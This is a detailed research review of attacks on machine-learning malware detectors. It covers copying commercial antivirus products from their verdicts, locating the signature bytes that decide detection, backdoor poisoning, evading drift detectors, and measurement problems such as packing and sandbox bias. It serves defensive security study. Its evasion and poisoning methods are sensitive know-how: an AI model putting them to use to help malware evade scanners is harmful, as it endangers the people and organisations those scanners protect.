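Two unrelated detectors that each classify 99% of the same files correctly must agree on at least 98% of them, so shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than overall agreement. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tested 180 attack set-ups against each of three image classifiers. They found that copies reproduced a target's correct answers much better than its errors, so high agreement was easier to achieve with more accurate targets.

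### Which part of the detector leaks

Attackers use queries of this kind to approximate the classifier. They usually get the feature extractor separately, by reverse-engineering the software on a customer's computer. They can also locate signatures by altering a file and watching when the verdict changes, without learning anything about a classifier.

None of this reveals which files were in the training data. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) treats that as a different attack, membership inference, which exploits differences between a model's answers on its training files and on other files. The decision tree that Aryal and colleagues trained for their label-flipping experiment is an extreme case, since it correctly classified 99.96% of its training files and 59.7% of its test files. If an attacker has a file with an even chance of having been in the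 training set, that chance drops to about 0.1% when the tree misclassifies the file and rises to about 63% when the tree classifies it correctly.

A better-fitted detector would reveal much less. The leak would probably matter most when a vendor trains on customers' private documents, and less for malware samples, because a malware author can already guess from the verdict whether the vendor knows a file. The malware experiments described here did not measure this leak.

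### Copies of four antivirus products

Against public models, Rigaki and Garcia's best surrogates reached 97.8% agreement with EMBER's model and 99.1% with one trained on SOREL-20M, a public collection of data on 20 million files. Unusually, these surrogates received each file's true label as an input, which makes the target's verdict easier to predict but makes the surrogates useless as detectors. The researchers also knew which features the targets used, and their queries came from the same collections as the targets' training data. When they queried the SOREL models with EMBER's files, the best agreement fell to about 96%, and the targets flagged 8% and 11% of the harmless files.

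They then tried to copy four commercial antivirus products, whose names they withheld, using 4,000 queries for each. The products ran on machines without an internet connection and scanned files without running them. The researchers didn't know the products' features or training data, so they described each file with EMBER's features. In the most successful attack, they also trained the surrogate on EMBER's labelled data, which took no queries, and gave the products' verdicts 80% of the weight.

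The table shows the best agreement for the same neural network with and without the extra data, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Product | Product's own accuracy | Agreement, trained on verdicts alone | Agreement, with extra labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.20% | 78.55% | 97.37% |
| 2 | 99.94% | 82.38% | 99.00% |
| 3 | 99.47% | 82.79% | 98.58% |
| 4 | 96.91% | 78.82% | 96.93% |

The extra data raised agreement by 16 to 19 percentage points, although it contains information only about which files are malicious, not about the products. Someone who labeled every file correctly would agree with a product at a rate equal to the product's accuracy. That rate was higher than the best copy's agreement for three of the products and equal to it for the fourth.

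Product 1's copy seems to have reproduced almost none of the product's mistakes. It was right on 99.11% of the test files, more than the product itself. Putting the three figures into the formula gives b ≈ 0.03%, which means the copy repeated roughly a dozen of the product's 770 or so mistakes. Product 4's copy repeated about a third of that product's mistakes. So these experiments are good evidence that 4,000 queries and some public data can produce a decent malware detector, but weaker evidence that they can reproduce a particular product.

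In Rigaki and Garcia's evasion tests, malware altered to get past a surrogate got past the antivirus products less often than malware altered against the products directly. Overall, it also did no better than malware altered against the public EMBER and SOREL models, which an attacker can download without sending any queries. Rigaki and Garcia still prefer surrogates because a fixed public model ages and attacking a product directly is slow. They stopped one direct attack after 24 hours, before it had finished.

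### Kaspersky's test of a network like its own

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky has published its own test, which the catalogue PromptRiskDB dates to June 2021. The company trained a neural network on about 300 million files. At a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, the network caught about 60% of malware. *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks* (2023), an entry in AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the target as one of Kaspersky's own models, but Kaspersky described it as "similar to our product model".

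How much an attacker has to copy depends on where the detector's parts run. If the whole model is on the customer's computer, the attacker can recover it from the software, as researchers did with the Cylance antivirus product. If a server does everything, the attacker sees neither the model nor the features. Kaspersky considers this setup hard to attack but often impractical, because it creates a lot of traffic and the law restricts sending customers' files. Vendors therefore often extract the features on the customer's computer and send only those to a classifier in the cloud.

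Kaspersky tested this last arrangement, assuming that the attacker had recovered the extractor. It collected files that the original network had not trained on, labelled them with verdicts from either the network or the full product, and trained surrogates of various sizes. It then altered malware to evade the surrogates and tested the altered files on the original network. Alterations computed directly on the original network had let about 89% of the malicious files escape detection. Those computed on the surrogates worked about as well but took more steps.

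Kaspersky did not report how often the surrogate agreed with the original detector or how many queries were used. It altered feature values within the limits a real file would impose, but did not report whether the resulting programs still ran. A useful control would have been a surrogate trained on the same features with labels from another source. If that had worked equally well, it would be important to keep the feature extractor secret, and protecting the verdicts would hardly matter. Kaspersky also points out that its products have other layers of defense, including analysis of running programs and human analysts.

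### AVHunter and the decisive bytes

The largest experiment of this kind appeared in September 2026. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AVHunter, a method from the group behind Bi-Iocane. The researchers tested ten commercial products and ClamAV, an open-source scanner, on 241,070 Windows files, about half of them malware and none larger than a megabyte. For each piece of malware that a product flagged, they altered parts of the file and used the changing verdicts to find a small set of bytes on which detection depended. They then trained one neural network per product to predict both the verdict and the location of such bytes.

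On about 40,000 test files per product, the copies agreed with the products 97.43% of the time on average. Rigaki and Garcia's two best methods, retrained on the same files, reached 94.67% and 94.50%. This time, accuracy alone cannot explain the agreement. The products were right on 91.46% of the files on average, so a classifier that labeled every file correctly would have agreed with them less often than the copies did. This was true for each of the 11 products.

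By the formula above, AVHunter's copies repeated about 87% of the products' mistakes. Two products that missed a lot of malware raise that average, but it is still far above the figure for product 1 in the earlier study. Rigaki and Garcia's better method also repeated about 87% when retrained, so AVHunter's design is probably not the main reason for the higher figure. The test may have been easier, because AVHunter's training and test files had the same mix of malware types, whereas Rigaki and Garcia tested on files newer than their query files.

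Yang and colleagues measured agreement at a default threshold of 0.5 rather than at a fixed false-positive rate, and they don't report how many false alarms the copies raised. The average copy disagreed with its product on about 1,030 test files. If a tenth of those were harmless files that only the copy flagged, its false-positive rate would be at least 0.5%, which is far too high for a commercial scanner. That would matter more to a competitor who wanted to sell the copy than to a malware author.

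The researchers retested seven of the products after three and seven months of updates to see how quickly the copies went out of date. Average agreement between the copies and the products fell from 97.53% to 96.39% and then to 95.94%. But the researchers used the same test files each time, and a vendor has little reason to stop detecting old malware, so its verdicts on those files should be fairly stable. The result suggests that vendors seldom replace existing detections, but it doesn't show how well a seven-month-old copy would predict verdicts on new malware.

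#### Patterns or a learned model?

Changing fewer than 20 bytes stopped detection for 93.26% of the malware tested, averaged over the 11 products. This suggests that signatures had caught those files, because so small a change would barely affect the features of a learned model that summarizes the whole file.

The finding also suggests that no other part of the scanner had recognized these files. If a learned model in the same scanner had also classified a file as malware, the product should have kept flagging it after the signature stopped matching. Much of what these products' verdicts reveal therefore appears to be pattern matching, and an attacker who copies the verdicts may learn little about any learned model the vendor uses.

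ClamAV's signatures are public, so the researchers could check AVHunter's results against them. They located the matching signature in 96.64% of the malware they examined, and in 97.39% of those files it overlapped with the bytes that AVHunter had found. This confirms that the method finds real signatures in a scanner that relies on them, but not that it does so in the ten commercial products, whose rules are secret. In those products, a few decisive bytes could instead be header values that a learned model weighs heavily, or bytes that the scanner needs to unpack the file.

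The count also has a selection problem. The researchers capped the search at 20 bytes per file, and they acknowledge that concentrating on files below the cap may favor simple detection rules. Files that a product recognizes by their overall statistics are the most likely to exceed the cap. The remaining 6.74% of files may therefore contain much of the evidence about learned models, but AVHunter provides the least information about those files.

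Two further tests suggest that the copies had located bytes that influence the products' verdicts. When the researchers changed the regions a copy had marked, malware evaded the copied product 83.78% of the time on average, compared with 9.43% and 20.87% for two general methods that don't look for such regions. In a separate check of 48 programs, about 92% still worked after the change. Harmless programs containing the marked bytes triggered false alarms in nine of the 11 products, so a copy could also help an attacker spoof labels.

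These tests all used static scanning. A product that misses a file on disk may still stop it when it runs, or after checking it against the vendor's servers. The experiment also provides little evidence about learned models that operate only at those later stages.

### Query limits and monitoring

A vendor can't count the queries made to a scanner on an offline computer. AVHunter averaged about 66.5 queries and 1.9 seconds for each piece of malware it probed. If those averages apply to each product separately, probing the training malware alone took about 6.7 million queries per product, which one computer could finish in a little over two days.

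A cloud service can monitor and refuse queries. With a limit of 1,000 a day, one account would need more than 18 years for AVHunter's 6.7 million queries, but only four days for the 4,000 that Rigaki and Garcia used. Lowering the limit enough to stop the smaller attack would inconvenience ordinary customers. Rigaki and Garcia collected about 20,000 distinct program files by installing two versions of Windows and some common software, so a customer who scans one computer may well send more queries than their attack did.

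An attack is easier to detect from the content of its queries than from their number. AVHunter sends dozens of nearly identical versions of one program, and Rigaki warns that such queries risk detection or a rate limit. A service could look for near-duplicates by comparing each file with recent ones, even across accounts. Rigaki and Garcia's method is harder to spot because it sends thousands of different, unaltered files, as a company might when testing a product before buying it.

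Oliynyk and colleagues note in their survey that monitoring only alerts the owner to an attack, and that attackers can get around many defenses against model stealing. One common defense is to return a verdict without a score. Antivirus products normally do this already, and it did not prevent these copies. Neither Rigaki and Garcia nor Yang and colleagues tested a monitor, so the argument for monitoring is based on how the queries look, not on measured detection rates.

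Cloud analysis can still make a copy of the offline scanner less useful. One of the four products Rigaki and Garcia tested caught 77.1% of a sample of unaltered malware offline and 99.3% online, and another went from 82.5% to 99.9%. The products also downloaded updates when they connected, so cloud analysis may not account for all of the improvement. The other two hardly changed, one of them because it already caught everything. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, engines on VirusTotal may also run without cloud analysis, so their verdicts may come from a reduced version of the product.

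Yang and colleagues suggest other defenses but did not test them. A scanner could give misleading answers when it suspects probing, but if it were mistaken, a real customer would get a wrong verdict about a dangerous file. It could choose at random among several sets of patterns, which would make probing less precise, but unless every set covered the same malware, some files would pass on one scan and fail on the next. Vendors could also update signatures more often. Seven months of updates lowered the agreement of AVHunter's copies on old files by less than two points, so new signatures would probably have to replace the old ones, not just add to them, to make a copy obsolete.

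## Experiments that combine attacks and drift detection

The attacks described so far only had to get past a scanner or a classifier. Some systems add a drift detector, which looks for files unlike those in the classifier's training data. The classifier is more likely to be wrong about such files, so the system sends them to human analysts, who can block them or add them to the training data with correct labels. *Trident* (2026) describes retraining on expert labels as the main response to concept drift, but a costly and slow one. To evade such a system, an attacker needs malware that the classifier labels benign and no analyst examines.

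### How a file reaches an analyst

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. Their own system, Transcendent, rejects a verdict when the file fits the chosen class poorly. With a classifier like Drebin's, they measure fit by the distance from the decision boundary, so a file that only just counts as harmless fits the harmless class badly. Transcendent then compares the file x with older files whose labels are known:

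p(x, class) = the share of known files in the class that fit it no better than x does.

Credibility is this share for the class that the classifier chose. Confidence is 1 minus the largest such share for any other class. Suppose the classifier labels an app harmless. If 4% of known harmless apps fit the harmless class no better than this app does, the verdict's credibility is 0.04. If 30% of known malware fits the malware class no better than this app does, the verdict's confidence is 0.70. Transcendent rejects the verdict if its credibility is below a threshold set for the chosen class, and some versions also require a minimum confidence.

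Barbero and colleagues tested this on Android apps, with thresholds chosen to reject less than 15% of verdicts on the earliest data. Over the next four years, the system rejected about 26 apps a day, well within the estimated capacity. They write that in two of the three versions the classifier would have been wrong about every rejected app, because its precision and recall on those apps were zero. But neither measure counts harmless apps that the classifier correctly passes. That rate comes to about 38,600 rejected apps, and the whole collection contained only 26,387 malicious ones, so at least 12,000 of the rejected apps were harmless. In a related test, the classifier raised only about 3,500 false alarms in almost five years, so it had probably judged most of those 12,000 apps correctly, and analysts would have gained little by checking them.

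Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, measure unfamiliarity differently. CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original features from it. Training penalizes poor reconstruction. It also penalizes the network for placing files of the same class far apart or files of different classes close together. CADE then finds the center of each class and scores a new file by

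A(x) = |d(x) − m| / MAD.

Here d(x) is the file's distance from the center, m is the median distance among the training files, and MAD is the median absolute difference between those distances and m, leaving out a scaling constant. CADE calculates this score for every class and marks the file as drifting if the lowest score is above 3.5.

When analysts can label only a few files, choosing them well can make retraining much more effective. In one test, a classifier trained on older Android apps had an F1 score of 0.70 on newer ones. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Retraining with 150 newly labelled apps selected by CADE raised the score to 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the same number selected by Transcend, Transcendent's predecessor. Yang and colleagues assumed that nobody had poisoned the training data and left attacks on CADE itself to later work.

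### Is a poisoned detector easier to evade?

The review by He and colleagues includes two original experiments. The first, which does not involve a drift detector, tests whether poisoning a malware detector also makes it more vulnerable to adversarial examples, as earlier research had found for image classifiers.

He et al. reused the Jigsaw Puzzle study's 149,534 Android apps and its backdoor for hiding a single malware family, again poisoning about 0.1% of the training data (100 harmless apps). For each of seven families, they chose 100 malicious apps that both the poisoned model and a clean one detected. They then altered these apps with AdvDroidZero, an attack that modifies a real app step by step, using the detector's output to choose the next change. They limited the attack to ten queries per app.

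The table gives the share of apps that evaded each model. In the second column, the trigger could use any feature. The third column shows how often that trigger still worked after He and colleagues removed the parts an attacker could not add to a real app. In the last column, the trigger used only feasible changes from the start.

| Family | Evasion, poisoned / clean model, any trigger | Trigger success after removing infeasible parts | Evasion, poisoned / clean model, feasible trigger |
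|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 38% / 28% | 25% | 40% / 28% |
| Tencentprotect | 33% / 22% | 24% | 41% / 34% |
| Anydown | 46% / 36% | 44% | 37% / 33% |
| Leadbolt | 43% / 31% | 11% | 47% / 31% |
| Eldorado | 28% / 29% | about 0% | 18% / 32% |
| Jiagu | 33% / 29% | 21% | 29% / 32% |
| Kuguo | 13% / 31% | about 0% | 31% / 31% |

In the second column, poisoning seems to have helped the attacker with Leadbolt (43% against 31%) and hindered it with Kuguo (13% against 31%). These differences are uncertain because a rate of 30% measured on 100 apps has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a larger one. The 95% range for Leadbolt runs from a decrease of 1 point to an increase of 25, so the result is compatible with no effect. The range for Kuguo is a decrease of 7 to 29 points.

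He and colleagues made 21 such comparisons, including seven with triggers that no real app could carry. Four of the 21 fell outside their 95% ranges, two in each direction, when chance alone would put about one outside. Some poisoned models therefore probably differed from clean ones, but not in a consistent direction. Across all 21 comparisons, the average evasion rate was 32.7% for poisoned models and 29.7% for clean ones.

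These calculations treat the two rates in each pair as independent. He and colleagues tested both models on the same 100 apps, so the true uncertainty may be smaller, but they report only totals. They also don't report results from retraining a model with the same poison, which would show how much evasion varies between training runs.

Their explanation is that an adversarial example can exploit a backdoor only if real changes to an app can reproduce enough of the trigger. The second and third columns fit this fairly well, since evasion rose in all five families where the reduced trigger still worked and in neither of the two where the trigger failed. The last column fits less well, because feasible triggers hid 92% of Eldorado apps, 96% of Jiagu and 83% of Kuguo, yet poisoning did not make evasion easier in any of those families. Ten queries may be too few to assemble even a feasible trigger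 by accident.

He and colleagues also suggest that defenders could plant an infeasible trigger to make a detector harder to evade. The seven comparisons with such triggers are poor evidence for this defense. Evasion fell in three families, by 6, 7 and 11 points, but all three decreases are within the range of sampling error. In Tencentprotect, evasion rose by 21 points, which is outside that range.

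An attacker who planted the backdoor would normally just use the trigger, since the feasible triggers hid between 56% and 100% of the intended family. The experiment is more relevant to whether one attacker's poisoning makes a detector easier for other attackers to evade, but it provides no good evidence that this happens.

### Adversarial examples that a drift detector flags

The second experiment tests whether Transcendent can recognize adversarial examples. He et al. took 1,000 malicious apps detected by Drebin and another 1,000 detected by APIGraph, which also uses the meaning of system calls. With ten queries per app, AdvDroidZero got 502 past Drebin and 392 past APIGraph. With 30 queries, it got 600 past Drebin and 551 past APIGraph.

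He and colleagues then ran the successful files through three versions of Transcendent. They counted a file as flagged only if its credibility and confidence were both low, a stricter rule than Transcendent's own. Transcendent flagged most of the adversarial examples, and its best version flagged nearly all of them. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) also mentions earlier research in which a drift detector unexpectedly caught adversarial malware.

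A likely reason is that an attack that stops as soon as the verdict changes leaves the file just beyond the decision boundary. The file then fits the harmless class poorly and still fits the malware class fairly well, so both scores are low.

He and colleagues acknowledge that false positives matter but do not report how many ordinary files Transcendent flagged. They attribute false positives to genuine drift and recommend using the method soon after training, when there has been little drift. But their thresholds are quartiles of the scores of correctly classified files, so they would cause false alarms even without drift.

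With the lowest quartile as the threshold, a quarter of correctly classified files have low credibility and a quarter have low confidence, so anywhere from 0% to 25% could have both and be flagged. With the median, the range is 0% to 50%. With the highest quartile, 75% of files are low on each score, so the two groups must overlap and the range is 50% to 75%. These ranges assume that few files have identical scores. For Drebin's linear classifier, both scores depend on the distance from the same boundary, so they will tend to be low together and the true rates are probably toward the top of each range.

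A catch rate near 100% would be impressive with 1% false alarms but not with 50%. Even at the lowest threshold, an app store that received 10,000 harmless apps a day might have to review as many as 2,500 of them, far more than the 80 files that an average company can label. The experiment shows that adversarial examples tend to have low scores, but not that analysts could find them among all the other low-scoring files.

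### When the analysts can open only 500 files

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, by Mingyue Yang, David Lie and Nicolas Papernot (August 2026), includes the limit on analysts' time in its definition of success. The analysts inspect the 500 most unfamiliar files from one month and block any malware among them. An altered malicious file m therefore succeeds only if

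- the classifier labels m harmless, and
- m looks less unfamiliar than the 500th file on the analysts' list.

The analysts saw 8% of the month's 6,212 Windows files and 12% of its 4,103 Android apps. These high shares favor the defender. If a vendor received the estimated 560,000 new malware files a day and could label 80, its analysts would see one in 7,000.

The attacker knows 10% of the original training files and uses them to build surrogate models. One version of the attack uses a surrogate classifier to search for a change that makes malware score as harmless. The other uses a surrogate of CADE's autoencoder to search for a change that moves malware toward the center of the harmless class. Each produces one change that the attacker can apply to any malicious file. The changes are in feature space and can only increase feature values. On Windows, they are limited to 17 of the 2,381 features.

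Attacks that made larger changes generally fooled the classifier more often when it ran alone. Yang, Lie and Papernot scaled each Windows feature to between 0 and 1. Attacks that used the surrogate classifier fooled the real one 77.7% of the time when changes were limited to 0.25, and every time when the limit was 0.75 or more. After CADE was added, larger changes could make attacks less successful against the whole system. In the Windows tests where attacks fooled the classifier every time, any remaining failures must have come from CADE.

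This happens because large changes produce feature values that seldom occur in the training data, and CADE's autoencoder places such files far from the center of the harmless class. The attack that used a surrogate autoencoder lost less of its success because it was designed to move files toward that center. The choice of features also matters. On Android, combined success fell for two of the three surrogates when the attacker changed 100 features instead of 50 from a pool of 200, but it could rise again when the attacker changed 200 features from a pool of 1,000.

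Transcendent reacted differently because it measures distance from the decision boundary, not from the center of a class. Suppose the compressed version of a file is a single number, with malware below 0 and harmless files above 0. Five known harmless files lie at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, so their center is 2. All the known malware lies well below 0, so confidence is 1 in all the following cases and only credibility varies.

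| Where the altered malware lands | Transcendent's credibility | CADE's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, just past the boundary | 0 | 2.4 | Transcendent rejects it, CADE does not |
| 2, at the harmless center | 0.6 | 1 | Neither objects |
| 6, far past the harmless files | 1 | 7 | CADE flags it, Transcendent does not |

At 6, the file is further from the boundary than every known harmless file, so Transcendent treats it as an excellent fit. This matches the experiments in which Transcendent used CADE's compressed features, where large changes computed on the surrogate classifier worked better against it than those computed on surrogate autoencoders. When Transcendent used the classifier's internal features instead, the attacks succeeded much more often and the choice of surrogate mattered less.

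The example suggests that running both detectors would catch some attacks that one of them alone would miss, but Yang, Lie and Papernot did not test the combination. An attacker could still aim for the center, and the two detectors would have to share the 500 places on the analysts' list.

### Why more poison can help the defender

The same study tested clean-label backdoors. The developer adds the most unfamiliar recent files to the training data, then retrains the classifier and the drift detector. The attacker supplies harmless files that carry the trigger, and these files must look unfamiliar enough to be added. When malware later carries the trigger, it must look familiar enough to stay off the analysts' list.

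With 100 poisoned Windows files, a trigger from the surrogate classifier succeeded every time against the classifier alone, but adding more poisoned files could reduce the attacker's success against the whole system. Yang, Lie and Papernot's explanation is that the autoencoder must give different training files different compressed versions in order to reconstruct them, and room near the harmless center is limited. As the number of poisoned files grows, training pushes them outward, along with malware that has the same trigger.

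Some of the measurements support this explanation. When CADE compressed Windows files to eight numbers and the attacker's surrogate did the same, increasing the poison from 100 files to 1,000 raised the average distance from the harmless center from 1.15 to 2.33. (The original training set had 17,565 harmless files, so 1,000 is about 5% of the harmless files after poisoning.) When CADE used 128 numbers, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, as expected if crowding were the cause. But on Android, even with 128 numbers, increasing the poison from 500 files to 4,000 raised the distance from 1.72 to 2.39. With triggers from the surrogate classifier, the distance hardly rose or even fell. Crowding is a plausible explanation, but how much it matters depends on the data and the trigger.

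The experiment also adds only the attacker's files during retraining. A real batch would include ordinary files too, which might weaken the backdoor or change where the autoencoder places it.

Some systems work around the shortage of analysts by retraining on the model's own predicted labels. *ADAPT* (2025) takes this approach. It warns that poisoned files could lead such a system to reinforce its own mistakes, and describes defense against targeted poisoning as an open problem.

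### Whether the results conflict

He and colleagues found that the drift detector Transcendent flagged most adversarial examples, while Yang, Lie and Papernot found attacks that got past both a classifier and a drift detector. These results are compatible because the attacks were set up differently. He and colleagues' attack, AdvDroidZero, received feedback only from the classifier, so its search could stop as soon as an app passed. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested every attack against both the classifier and the drift detector, and their attacker could make changes large enough to move a file well past the classifier's decision boundary.

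How far an attack pushes malware into the region that the classifier labels harmless may matter more than whether it accounts for the drift detector. The attack computed on the surrogate classifier ignores drift, yet it did well against Transcendent because it pushed malware deep into that region. An attacker using AdvDroidZero might get a similar benefit by continuing to modify the app after the classifier labels it harmless. But each further change would have to work in a real app, and it could make the app easier for CADE to flag.

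Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, considered a monitor that looks for shifts in the classifier's scores across many files, and gave the attacker full access to the classifier. In their least noticeable attack, the share of malware scoring below any given value changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the share that the classifier missed can't have risen by more than that. The attack avoided attention mainly because it had so little effect. Larger changes fooled the classifier more often but also shifted the scores more.

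Neither Acharya and Zhang nor Yang, Lie and Papernot built working malware, so their success rates may be too high for attacks with real files. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a detector that adapts to drift but has no separate drift detector. Changing feature values succeeded 100% of the time, while changing real programs succeeded 13% of the time. The need for working files explains only part of this gap, because the attacker who changed feature values also had full knowledge of the model, and the one who changed programs could only query it.

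A direct test would give AdvDroidZero feedback from both the classifier and the drift detector, then rank the resulting apps among a month of ordinary ones. The number that reached the analysts' list would measure how much protection remains when the attacker has to build real apps and the analysts have limited time.

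## Measurements of feature extraction, sandboxes and ageing models

A learned detector can miss malware even when nobody has poisoned its training data or crafted inputs to evade its classifier. Its extractor may fail to read a file, or its training data may describe computers and software unlike those it protects. Some of these failures are accidental and malware authors provoke others, but the detector's resulting mistakes often look the same.

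### Packed files

Packing stores a program in compressed or encrypted form, along with a short routine that restores it when the file is run. An extractor that doesn't run the file can read only the headers, the routine and a large block of random-looking bytes. Companies also pack legitimate software, and *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) mentions faster downloads and the protection of intellectual property as reasons.

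A model can still learn to treat packing as a sign of malware. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) traces this to training sets in which malware is packed much more often than harmless software. Suppose a training set has 1,000 malicious files, 500 of them packed, and 1,000 harmless files, 50 of them packed. A rule that flags every packed file, whatever the file does, would be correct for about 91% of the files it flags. If a company used the same rule on 1,000,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious files with the same packing rates, it would get 50,000 false alarms and catch 500 pieces of malware.

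The 2018 study tested for this shortcut by packing both the harmless and malicious test files with UPX, a popular packer, and scanning them again. Packing doesn't change a program's behavior, so any new false alarms must come from the packing.

Packing may hide less from a model than from a human analyst. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) found that static models could still detect malware packed with off-the-shelf tools. Common packers leave parts of a file untouched, and the models relied more on headers, sections and text strings when a file was packed. A developer interpreting such a result also needs the false-positive rate on packed harmless files, because a model that flags every packed file will catch all packed malware.

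Dambra and colleagues also warn that tools for identifying packers may miss custom ones, so some of the hard-to-detect malware families may have used packers that nobody recognized. Joyce and colleagues could name a packer for about 6% of the malicious files in EMBER2024, but they relied on antivirus engines to identify packers, so the true share is probably higher.

### Files the extractor cannot read

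The Android detector MaMaDroid models the order of an app's API calls (calls to functions that Android and its libraries provide). To do this, it needs a map of which functions in the app call which others. In *MaMaDroid*, Mariconti, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2016) could not extract this map from 4.6% of their apps, but judged that this did not really affect their evaluation. A product, however, also has to handle the apps for which extraction fails.

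Feature extraction can also fail more often on malware than on harmless apps. *A Family of Droids* (2018) reused MaMaDroid's code with a limit of six hours per app, and extraction failed for 98 harmless apps (3.6%) and 251 malicious ones (9.3%). A commercial scanner would need a much shorter limit, so it would probably fail more often. About 700 apps also produced no usable recording when run, whether people or an automatic tool operated them.

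Suppose an app store receives 90,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious apps, and its extractor fails at these rates. The extractor cannot read 3,240 of the harmless apps and 930 of the malicious ones. If the store accepts unreadable apps, its recall cannot exceed 90.7%, however good the classifier is. If it rejects them, its false-positive rate is at least 3.6%. If it sends all 4,170 to analysts who can label 80 files a day, they will need 52 days.

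When feature extraction fails, the worst choice is probably to treat the file as an ordinary one with no features. Drebin adds up the weights of the strings it finds, so an app that yielded no strings would score zero and pass at any threshold above zero. A system should record failed extraction as a separate outcome.

When a Windows program is too malformed to parse, a system can fall back on features that need no parsing, as EMBER2024's extractor does. Joyce and colleagues trained separate detectors on Linux, PDF and Android files, for which their extractor computes only these features, and measured ROC AUCs of 0.9933, 0.9912 and 0.9868. These results are encouraging, but they come from complete files in other formats, not from malformed Windows programs. A developer would need to measure recall and false alarms separately on files that can't be parsed, and perhaps set a different threshold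 for them.

Extraction also gets worse as software changes. *Android App Feature Extraction* (2024), a review of the tools used in research, found that most could not keep up with changes to Android and that their developers updated them irregularly or never. These tools cannot fully analyze parts of newer apps, including harmless ones.

Attackers can cause similar failures deliberately. Haque and colleagues give the example of SoumniBot, an Android trojan that hinders analysis by obfuscating its manifest. Drebin draws half of its feature sets from an app's manifest. Analysts may not be able to tell from an error log alone whether an attacker or an outdated tool caused a failure.

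### From the sandbox to the user's computer

Dynamic analysis can reveal what a packed program does, because the program unpacks itself when it runs. But a program's behavior also depends on the machine it runs on. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well detectors trained on sandbox recordings work on real users' computers.

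Kaya and colleagues used data from an antivirus vendor that had recorded about a million runs of some 26,000 Windows programs in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. About 900 of the programs were malware. The vendor's earlier checks had failed to classify any of them, so its behavioral detector was the last check. Kaya and colleagues also collected recordings of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained on programs first seen before April 1, 2018, and tested on later ones.

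The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 1% for the type of model that did best on users' computers.

| Training recordings | Test recordings | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 1 | 95.0% |
| Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 2 | 70.4% |
| Sandbox 1 | Users' computers | 16.7% |
| Users' computers | Users' computers | 49.5% |

Kaya and colleagues had so little malware from users' computers that they chose the best model settings on the test data, which somewhat inflates even the low figures. When they chose settings on sandbox 1 instead, recall on users' computers was 11.2% for the sandbox-trained model and 43.5% for the one trained on users' recordings.

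#### Why recall fell

Part of the drop came from the choice of programs. Sandbox studies usually include a lot of malware that simpler checks would already have stopped, whereas the vendor's behavioral detector received only the programs those checks had not stopped. When Kaya and colleagues matched the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to the mix on users' computers, recall fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, although every recording still came from a sandbox.

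The harmless programs were also harder to classify. Almost 8% of those in the test came from Microsoft, and nearly all of these were updates to its antivirus software. Such updates make sensitive changes to a computer, as malware often does. The model trained on users' recordings scored them almost two and a half times as high as the average harmless program.

Differences between machines account for much of the remaining gap. In one sandbox, a file name containing "Spotify" appeared for 3% of programs, all malicious, while on users' computers it appeared for 0.2%, none malicious. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such false clues, which seem to come from how each sandbox was set up and what was installed on it.

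Malware that detects a sandbox often stops early to avoid analysis. As a result, many sandbox recordings of malware were very short, and the models learned to treat short recordings as suspicious. This rule failed on users' computers, where short recordings were no more likely than long ones to come from malware. *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings* (Kaya, 2023) describes this kind of advantage, which attackers gain without deliberately altering an input to fool the model.

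#### What retraining gained

Training on users' recordings roughly tripled recall, to 49.5%. Kaya and colleagues also gave files with disputed labels a value between harmless and malicious, and trained the model to treat different recordings of one program alike. Together, these changes raised recall only to 51.8%, a gain of about nine programs in a test set with roughly 400 pieces of malware. For models trained on sandbox recordings, using a better mix of malware families and training the model to treat a program's recordings from the two sandboxes alike raised recall from 16.7% to 21.6%.

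Training on more data might help more. In a separate test, recall rose from 35% with a quarter of the users' training data to 41% with half and 46% with all of it. Recall was still rising at the full set, which contained only about 500 malicious programs, so a vendor with far more recordings could plausibly do better. Kaya and colleagues doubt that extra data would close the gap with the sandbox results, because the programs would still be hard to classify and would still behave differently on different machines.

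A product whose last check has a recall of 17% can catch far more than 17% of malware overall, because its earlier checks also stop some. Kaya and colleagues give the example of a product whose static checks stop 95% of malware and whose behavioral detector stops 80% of the rest. It would miss 10 of every 1,000 malicious programs. If the behavioral detector had the measured recall of 49.5%, the product would miss about 25, and with 16.7%, about 42. The tested detectors also wait until a program has finished running, by which time ransomware may have encrypted the user's files.

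### How a random split reveals the future

Kaya and colleagues split their data by date because a random split would have let the models train on programs that appeared after those in the test set. Malware authors release many variants of the same program. If a variant from June is in the training set, a detector can easily recognize a variant from March, even if the whole family was unknown then.

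Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect of ageing on malware detectors, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They first used cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. A reimplementation of Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91, and MaMaDroid had 0.83. When they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

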